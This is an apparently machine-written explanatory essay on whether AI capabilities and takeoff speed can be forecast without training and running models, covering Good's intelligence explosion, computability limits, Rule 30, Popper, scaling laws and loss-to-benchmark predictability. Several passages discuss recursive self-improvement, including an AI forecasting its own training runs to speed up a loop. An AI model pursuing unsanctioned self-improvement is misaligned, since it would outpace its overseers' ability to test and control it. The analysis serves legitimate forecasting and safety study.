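# Limits on forecasting AI capability jumps and takeoff speed from empirical observation

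## What does it mean that an AI system's abilities are known only by running it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire their abilities through training on large amounts of data, and their developers mostly learn what a new system can do by running and testing it. This is unusual for an engineered product. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear before it is built, but nobody can calculate as dependably how well a planned AI model will write software, or whether it will be able to carry out AI research. This matters to the dispute over how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did the work of improving it. Some people infer that very rapid progress could begin without warning, while others infer that progress would have to be slow, because an AI designing its successor would still need to build and test it, as human developers do.

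### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm changes the weights to make correct predictions more likely. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts.

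In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a memory.

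The abilities of a new model are "discovered, not designed", in the sense that nobody writes a list of them into the model at any stage. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify the procedure for learning from data, not how the network should produce a given result. For example, trained models learn that apples grow on trees without anyone entering that fact.

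The slogan fits pretraining better than post-training, where developers choose skills such as mathematics or programming and reward the model for success at them. But choosing a skill does not determine how good the model will get at it, and developers would have little need to keep stopping to test if they knew the result beforehand. The growing importance of post-training also makes forecasting harder, because the quantity researchers predict best is pretraining loss (a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen), which is settled before post-training begins.

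### What counts as a capability

Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to find out what a model can do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin explain why it isn't safe to treat a high score as proof of an ability or a low score as proof that the ability is missing.

Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin fails in a badly lit room, he has not lost his skill. Similarly, a language model may fail at a task it is able to do because of how the request is worded or how each next word is chosen. In a well-known case given by CSET, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance "elicitation". It includes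 prompts, tools, extra computing time and small amounts of additional training.

High scores can mislead too, since Kevin may have memorised which vases are which. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail.

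Their own definition addresses both problems. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it "tries". A model is trying if an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require an inner will. A tester can often check this by altering the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model that is only following an instruction to print 57 for every question will fail this check. The tester discards outputs that are not attempts and measures success on the rest.

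On this account, a trained network has a capability whether or not anyone has tested for it, but people learn of it only through testing. The definition requires only that the capability appear under *some* set of conditions, so one successful prompt can establish it, while even a hundred failures can't rule it out because an untried prompt might have worked. Testing can also take a long time. CSET notes that almost a year passed after the release of the model GPT-4 before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks.

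Nobody can try every prompt, so a workable definition of a capability is what a system can do on a stated kind of task when testers make a reasonable effort to get its best performance. A capability jump is then a gain between successive systems that is well above the previous trend. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on the choice of trend and on testing both systems with equal care. If testers did a poor job of drawing out the older system's abilities, part of the apparent jump comes from the difference in testing.

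### Good's argument and the speed of a takeoff

Skill at AI research differs from other capabilities because a system that has it can help produce the next system. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design still better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

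The 1965 paper is usually cited for this idea, but Good described it earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of a lecture at IBM. He wrote that a machine costing perhaps $100 million would go to work on a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur.

Writers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute, because his definition already includes superior skill at design. But for one better machine to lead to an explosion, each successor must improve enough on its predecessor to keep the gains coming, and the rounds must not grow too long. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within two years, whereas ten rounds of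 a year each take ten years. Good's argument includes no figure for the generation time, which is the time one round takes, from designing a successor to having it tested and in use.

In the 1959 lecture, he had a hunch that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the time between having no very good machine and having many would be very short. His 1965 view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century is a reason to be careful with his hunches.

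Takeoff speed, the modern name for what Good was guessing at, is how fast AI passes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) finds the end points of such definitions hard to pin down. She proposes measuring how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI must also automate the physical industries it depends on, and the transformation takes years, which is still very quick by historical standards. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all.

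### Three claims of different strength

The statement that an AI system's abilities are known only by running it can mean at least three things:

- No method could ever predict a system's abilities without running it.
- No present method does so reliably.
- Trends across many past systems cannot be extended to the next one.

People slide between these easily, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

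The claim that an AI system's abilities cannot be forecast even in principle needs a proof, because however many forecasts fail, someone may still find a reliable method, which would refute it. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot compute, contains impossibility results about programs in general, but applying them to a particular trained model takes further argument. There are also reasons to think forecasting may be possible. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas a physicist has only a model of the material under study. CSET takes the "emergence" of abilities in neural networks to mean that inferring the whole from the parts is very difficult but not impossible.

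A complete specification of a model does not make its behavior easy to predict. Someone could in theory predict a model perfectly by working through every step of its training and then every step of its answers, but that would amount to training and running it. The more interesting question is whether anyone could ever learn what a system will do with much less work than it takes to build and run it.

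Testing the claim about present methods requires different evidence: predictions that researchers record before training a model and score afterwards. Few such predictions exist. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how abilities form during training, criticizes researchers for describing trained models in great detail but rarely saying beforehand what they expect a model to do. Abilities may therefore seem unpredictable partly because researchers rarely try to predict them.

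Researchers can use fitted formulas called scaling laws to estimate the final loss of a large training run in advance. But according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, theory often cannot specify when a network will handle unfamiliar cases or remain reliable, which is closer to what people want to know.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) offers evidence against the blanket claim that an AI system's abilities are known only by running it. The study used five suites of Pythia models, small public language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. It tested whether the formation of an internal component that attends to the previous token could warn that a model would soon learn to copy from repeated random sequences, since the component tends to form first. In four of the five suites, this warning came earlier than one based on loss, even when the loss method used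 the best possible threshold. The warning never came after the ability had appeared. The study's registered prediction was wrong because the component led by more than expected and loss also did better than expected. The method did forecast an ability, but only one simple skill in very small models, and only by observing a training run already under way. A developer deciding whether to start an expensive run needs an earlier forecast.

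Extending trends doesn't require understanding how models work. Harbour towns had usable tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides. We can judge this method by repeatedly fitting a trend line only to earlier systems, comparing it with the next system, and recording how large the errors were. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, in which forecasts made in 2021 dramatically underestimated how language models would perform on certain tasks by 2022. Forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. Two rounds with such different results are weak evidence of how reliable these forecasts are.

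Overall AI progress can be steady even if particular skills arrive irregularly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, yet they also write that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably". Forecasters also can't extrapolate a trend for an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

### Two opposite conclusions

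The argument for a takeoff without warning is that developers discover a system's abilities after training, and skill at AI research is one of those abilities. A developer could therefore train a system that is good enough at AI research to start rapid self-improvement before anyone knows that it is. CSET makes the more general point that sudden, unpredicted jumps in dangerous capabilities may leave no time for protective measures.

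A takeoff could come without warning if the decisive gain in ability were large compared with the remaining distance to takeoff, and if tests missed it or came too late. Unpredictability alone doesn't establish this. Unpredictable gains may still be small, in which case each new system would show testers a little more research skill than the last, and they could see a takeoff approaching. An unpredictable process can also stall.

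The argument that trial and error would slow AI progress starts from the same fact. If nobody can tell what a design will do until it has been trained and tested, an AI designing its successor can't tell either. It has to try designs and wait for results, and a full training run takes weeks or months. Good gave some support to this argument in 1965, when he wrote that the right design for an ultraintelligent machine would come through "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment", although he did not conclude that this process would slow later machines.

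The argument needs the premise that future methods will predict abilities no better than present ones. Present methods may be poor because human researchers have not found better ones, and a system far superior at research might find them. In a 1959 lecture, Good similarly remarked that relying on simulation alone for early neural networks could require a very large amount of experimentation, which correct theory would reduce considerably. An AI might also learn enough from small trials that need few resources, or run many trials at once. Only the claim that better prediction is impossible in principle would rule it out altogether, and even that would not establish how long each trial must take.

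The two conclusions can both be true. Self-improvement could go slowly, one trial at a time, and one of those trials could still produce a large surprise. Self-improvement could also happen quickly but be predicted in advance.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) offers some early evidence on whether AI can replace trials with forecasts. It tested language models on predicting how training runs would turn out. A small model that learned from records of fewer than a thousand runs matched Claude Opus 5, a far more general system, at forecasting loss curves. A model that could do this for untried designs could rank its own proposals before training any of them, and so skip the most compute-intensive step in a self-improvement loop. The models were much worse at forecasting reinforcement learning reward curves and run failures, which are also the outcomes developers write up least often.

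## Is there a reason in principle why a system must be run?

There are four serious arguments that no method could ever predict an AI system's abilities without running it, but they all fall short of proving this, for different reasons. Two are theorems about computer programs, one is a conjecture about simple rules with complicated results, and one is a philosophical argument about future knowledge.

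### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can determine from a program's text, in every case, whether it will finish.

Suppose someone has written such a checker, H, which takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will finish. We can then write a program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "finishes" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about at least one program.

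Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951, extends this result from finishing to almost everything else that programs do. It covers any property that depends only on a program's answers, not on how its text is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. One example is giving the right sum for every pair of whole numbers. If a checker C could decide this for any program, it would also solve the halting problem:

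1. Take any program P and input x, where the question is whether P finishes on x.
2. Write a new program Q. It runs P on x, throws away the result, and then uses a correct adding routine on whatever two numbers the user typed in.
3. Give the text of Q to C, without running Q.

If P finishes, Q always reaches the adding routine and gives correct sums, but if P never finishes, Q never answers and so lacks the property. C's result for Q would therefore show whether P finishes. No checker can determine that for all programs, so C can't exist. The same construction works for other properties if a suitable program replaces the adding routine.

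Being good at AI research looks like a property of this kind, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out establishing it by inspecting a particular model. The theorem rules out a single method that gives a correct answer for every possible program, over unlimited inputs and time. Someone who wants to know about one model, or one family of models, doesn't need such a method. Software engineers already work around the theorem by building checkers that sometimes answer "don't know", or that only err on the safe side.

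A benchmark is also finite. If a test has 500 questions and limits the model to 50,000 words on each, running the model on all 500 is certain to finish and gives the score. The score is therefore what computability theory calls "decidable". The score of a model that doesn't exist yet is also decidable if its developer has fixed the code, the data, the random starting weights and the number of training steps, because the training is certain to finish too.

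Even the question of whether any 100-word prompt would get a model to do a certain task is decidable, because a finite search would answer it. But with 50,000 words to choose from at each position, the search would cover about 10^470 prompts, so nobody will ever complete it. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether there is a shortcut that takes much less computation.

### The time hierarchy theorem

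Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n² steps but not in about n steps, where n is the length of the input. In the standard mathematical model, a computer can solve more problems in g(n) steps than in f(n) steps whenever g(n) grows faster than f(n) multiplied by its logarithm.

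No predictor can always work out what any program will answer within any limit of t steps, and always do so in far fewer than t steps. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the predictor on its own code and then gives a different answer from the one predicted. If the predictor were always that fast, the program would have time to do this within the limit, and the prediction would be wrong.

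This result is closer to a developer's problem because it concerns how much computation a prediction takes, but it still allows many useful forecasts. For each fast predictor, there is some program it gets wrong, but the program in the proof is designed solely to contradict the predictor, and nobody trains language models to do that. The theorem also allows savings by a constant factor, and a forecast that used a hundredth of the training run's compute would be very useful to a developer. It doesn't apply to a predictor that is right 95% of the time, or to one that predicts a score to within two points.

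*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what even a superintelligence could not work out, points out that such theorems are "about the worst case, not about your case". They don't rule out that every process people care about might have a shortcut. The essay's reason for doubting this is that people have looked hard for shortcuts in medicine and chess and have often failed to find them. That is a sensible reason, but it rests on particular searches, and the next one could find a shortcut.

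### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram makes the bolder claim that a great many ordinary systems, including some with very simple rules, have no shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is, in effect, to go through the same computation. By contrast, a formula gives the outcome of a million revolutions of an idealized planet around a star without anyone tracing them, as Pioneer Works' *Picture This* explains.

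Wolfram's favorite example is Rule 30, which colors rows of cells black or white, each based on the row above. If a cell and its right-hand neighbor were both white in the row above, the cell takes the color its left-hand neighbor had there. Otherwise it takes the opposite color. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a triangle with some regular stripes on the left and what looks like random speckle elsewhere. One can find the color of the center cell after n steps by running the rule, which takes about n² cell updates. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this center column. One is whether finding its nth cell must take at least on the order of n operations.

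The best-known example of irreducibility is therefore unproven. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes partial shortcuts. Given a suitable description of a diagonal of the pattern, the work needed to find a distant cell on it grows only with the logarithm of the distance. But one form of the description grows from 105 terms for diagonal 20 to 64,939 terms for diagonal 44, and the center column crosses a new diagonal at every step. The paper does not rule out a better method.

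It is hard to tell by looking at a rule whether it has a shortcut. Rule 102 has one, though it is about as simple as Rule 30. If black is 1 and white is 0, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbor, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) shows that after two steps the cell in the middle has entered the sum twice and cancels out, which leaves the original cell plus the one two places to its right. Repeating the argument shows that after 1,024 steps a cell is its original value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. Step-by-step simulation needs 524,800 updates to get the same answer. A long failure to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists, either. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way.

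Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all systems whose behavior isn't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain or computer has no general advantage over the system it is trying to predict. Wolfram applies this to AI predictors too in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict even though they can't predict the whole. An AI system's score on a test might be one such feature.

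It is also uncertain how far irreducibility applies to language models. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), Wolfram argues that input passes through most neural networks only once, and that such a shallow computation can't be irreducible. ChatGPT feeds its own words back in as it writes, which allows deeper computation in theory, but he thought it did little of this in practice. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering do much more. Training is a better candidate for irreducibility because it is a long sequence of adjustments, each starting from the weights left by the last.

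### Popper on future knowledge

Future AI systems will depend on new ideas as well as on computation. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper (1957) argued that nobody can foresee new ideas by scientific methods, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A person who could state tomorrow's theory in full would already have it. Popper used this argument against historicism, the belief that social science can find laws of history and use them to predict its course, as Marxists hoped to do. He reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it.

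*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the danger with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population growth and food supply of his time. Later advances in food production, which Malthus could not have known about, proved the prediction wrong.

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a logical proof. Elsewhere he gave a proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because it would arrive at the prediction only after the result. He extended this argument to societies of predictors. The argument doesn't obviously apply to a predictor that is outside the system it predicts and works faster than that system.

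The premise may also prove less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that it is true by definition if "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, and that people might still correctly predict much of what their successors will accept. The article also mentions a milder reply, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. The milder reply matters more for AI, because a forecast that some model will score 80% on a programming test next year doesn't require knowing the training method that will get it there.

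Popper limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge influences, and he did not object to predicting what will happen under stated conditions. A forecast of what a known design will do with ten times the data is such a prediction. His argument applies more strongly to a forecast of AI progress over a decade, since a new training method could upset the trend, as new farming methods upset Malthus's forecast.

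### Predicting the result without the moves

We can sometimes know how a process will end without knowing the steps in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, discusses a form of this called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell told him that no one could write such a story.

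*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they could be fairly confident that it would beat them.

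Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator has the same expectations about each player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

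The idea concerns predicting a stronger player without working through its calculations, and it does not hold for games as simple as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to AI systems that build other AI systems, where someone must approve a design without knowing exactly what the new system will do. Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement, would face the same restriction.

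Outcomes can therefore be more predictable than the steps that lead to them. But confidence that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that it is the stronger player, and people mostly learn that from earlier games. Chess ratings are calculated from past games and can be used to forecast results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available game points on average. A player who has never played has no rating, and a newly trained AI model is in much the same position. Vingean uncertainty explains how someone can forecast results from a known level of ability, but not how to forecast that level.

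### The reply from statistics

The main reply to the arguments from computation is that forecasters seldom need to predict a system's exact behavior. For example, a school formula gives the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, even though the paths of its molecules soon become unpredictable. An office room contains about 10^25 molecules of air, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe makes an exact forecast of a gas impossible after about fifty collisions.

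The formula works because pressure is the total effect of very many small impacts, whose random variations mostly cancel out. The typical variation, as a share of the total, is about one divided by the square root of the number of independent contributions. For 10^25 molecules, that is a few parts in ten trillion.

Rule 30 seems to have a regularity of this kind too. In the first billion cells of the center column, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Someone who can't work out the color of any particular cell could still reasonably predict that about half of the next million will be black. The evidence for this came from running the rule, and Wolfram had no proof that the balance would last. Trend lines in AI also rest on observation, without proof that they will continue.

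In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the reply on all 256 rules of Rule 30's type. They grouped cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which discards information. With blocks of three, this works if the coarse row follows a rule of its own. Running the original rule for three steps and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping them first and running the new rule for one step.

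They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. But if each group of three cells is treated as one coarse cell, which is black only when all three are black, the coarse row follows Rule 128. Under that rule, every black stretch loses one cell at each end per step, so a forecaster can tell when a large black patch will disappear without tracking the speckle around it.

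The count of 240 overstates how useful the result is for prediction. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version, and they did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be provably irreducible, and the predictable coarse version they found for it was trivial, showing only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the first row. Irreducible systems can have predictable features, but researchers have to find them, and they may not be the features of interest.

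Approximate shortcuts can also be useful. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a neural network with 270 million parameters that learned to judge chess positions from a leading chess program's evaluations. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games without searching ahead, but remained weaker than the program it learned from. The essay treats this shortfall as evidence that no compact substitute for search exists. For a forecaster who can tolerate some error, the result is at least as good evidence that an approximation that needs little computation can achieve most of the performance of search.

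The comparison with gases suits some predictions about AI better than others. Scaling laws resemble the gas laws because the loss they predict is an average over a very large amount of text. Whether a model can carry out one particular kind of cyberattack may be more like which molecule will hit a given patch of glass at noon, which no formula for pressure can be used to predict. Even a good law for averages can stop working. For example, the simple gas formula does not predict that steam will turn into water as it cools.

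### How much theory alone supports

No theorem discussed here proves that developers must run an AI system to learn its abilities. Such a proof would have to show that, for the training runs companies actually carry out, every forecast made with much less compute is badly wrong. The theorems rule out a perfect checker for all programs, and a perfect predictor that is always much faster than the program it predicts. If Popper is right, nobody can know the full content of a discovery in advance either. None of this rules out forecasting a planned model's test score to within a few points, using a hundredth of the compute needed to train it. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can make such forecasts.

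Even a proof of irreducibility would reveal little about takeoff speed. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a computer a thousand times faster completes them in a thousandth of the time. Irreducibility also doesn't imply sudden jumps. Nobody knows a quick way to find the billionth cell of Rule 30's center column, but after a million steps the share of black cells in that column was already within 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

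## How much can be predicted from training loss?

Developers can forecast the pretraining loss of a planned training run quite accurately. It is much harder to predict from that loss what the finished system will be able to do. A test score depends on details that the loss averages away and on post-training.

To measure the loss, researchers show a pretrained model some text that it did not see in training. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they record the probability the model gave it based on the text before it. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign and average the results. This average is the loss, which researchers also call the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

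### The scaling law

The usual formula relates the loss, L, to the compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. It is above zero because no amount of reading would let anyone predict some details, such as the name of a stranger's dog. The rest of the formula is the avoidable loss. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.15, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. Researchers commonly estimate C as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

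Suppose a developer trains three small models of the same design with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute, and measures losses of 2.2, 1.4 and 1.0. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.8, and the second lowered it by 0.4, half as much. If the drops keep halving, two more hundredfold increases will lower the loss by 0.2 and then 0.1. The developer can therefore predict a loss of 0.7 for a model with 100 million units of compute, 10,000 times more than the largest model trained so far. All the drops after the third model add up to 0.4, so the loss would approach 0.6 without reaching it. In the formula, E is 0.6, A is 1.6 and α is about 0.15.

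Small measurement errors matter a lot when extrapolating this far. If the developer had measured 1.02 instead of 1.0 for the third model, the same method would predict about 0.75 for the large one, with a floor of 0.68 instead of 0.6. Real forecasts use more than three small runs for this reason. They also depend on the large model following the same recipe as the small ones. A developer who switches to a better training method or a different mix of data has to refit the formula.

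OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a formula of this form to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, made shortly after the large run began and without any of its partial results, was very accurate. The accuracy reflects deliberate work, since predictable scaling was a large focus of the GPT-4 project. But this is only one success, and OpenAI itself chose to publish it.

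OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. These forecasts were mostly accurate too, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. The forecasts excluded the 15 hardest problems. A new ability would show up on those problems, but small models almost never solve them, so there is no trend to extend.

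### From the loss to a test score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where predictability is lost between a model's loss and its score on a multiple-choice test. The score is calculated from the model's probabilities in several steps.

On a question with four options, of which A is correct, a small model might give A, B, C and D probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, with the remaining 90% going to other possible outputs. A larger model might give the four options 12%, 15%, 2% and 1%.

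1. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The loss on that answer falls from 3.2 for the small model to 2.1 for the larger one, which is a clear improvement.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives back the probabilities, 4% and 12%. The larger model is still ahead.
3. The test ignores everything except the four options, so their probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The small model gave the options 10% in total, and A's share of that is 40%. The larger model gave them 30% in total, and A's share is again 40%. The improvement has disappeared.
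4. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability. The small model picks A and gets the point. The larger model picks B and doesn't.

The larger model assigned a much higher probability to the right answer, but it also assigned a higher probability to one wrong answer, B. A forecaster could not have predicted the increase for B from the loss on the correct answer.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute across the models in a family, where 1 is a perfect match. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm from step 1. Step 2 didn't change the correlations, because it leaves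 the models in the same order. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the lost predictability. The Brier score uses the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so it penalizes a near miss less than a confident mistake, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The researchers suggest forecasting those probabilities as well, since they also change with compute and might follow scaling laws of their own. A related dispute is whether the choice of scoring rule explains "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

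The correlations are for single questions, and scores averaged over many questions are easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others in which averaging over dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends than individual tasks did. The loss is itself a very broad average, which hides a lot of irregularity. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs, and found that the loss on an individual token often rose or fell suddenly. These changes were surprisingly consistent across runs, so they were not just noise. Someone who had watched one run could perhaps have anticipated some of them in the next, but not from the smooth average curve.

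It is therefore easier to forecast how good a model will be in general than how good it will be at a particular skill. But the question about takeoff concerns a particular skill, AI research, or at most a small group of skills. The evidence from multiple-choice tests is also limited, because the models were small and AI research involves long pieces of work with no list of options to choose from. A longer task gives a model more chances to make mistakes, so there is little reason to expect that predicting success from loss will be any simpler for AI research.

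### Which abilities come at which loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, along with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company had measured them on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. The latest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 45% at a loss of 0.8. (This is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average.)

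These changes in loss look small compared with the changes in the models' abilities. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully by writing out its steps. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for over a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

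Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. This admission matters because he also thinks that loss is the best single measure of progress and his company is unusually good at predicting it. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Such a forecast is hard to score because any remarkable ability in a model at 0.69 would make it look right.

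The list also describes the abilities after the fact. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the lower loss need not have caused the jump in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving over the same period. Some models have the same loss but different post-training, or different loss but the same post-training, and comparing them would help separate the effect of loss from that of other improvements.

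### What post-training adds

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that the loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The figures below come from an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

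| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score.

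GPT-4.5 is a weaker counterexample than it seems, however, because unlike o1 and o3 it was not trained to reason at length before answering. It is fairer to compare it with GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. This fits Kaplan's remark that loss predicts a model's strength after pretraining. Loss seems to be informative when post-training is similar, but a single pair of models can't show how informative.

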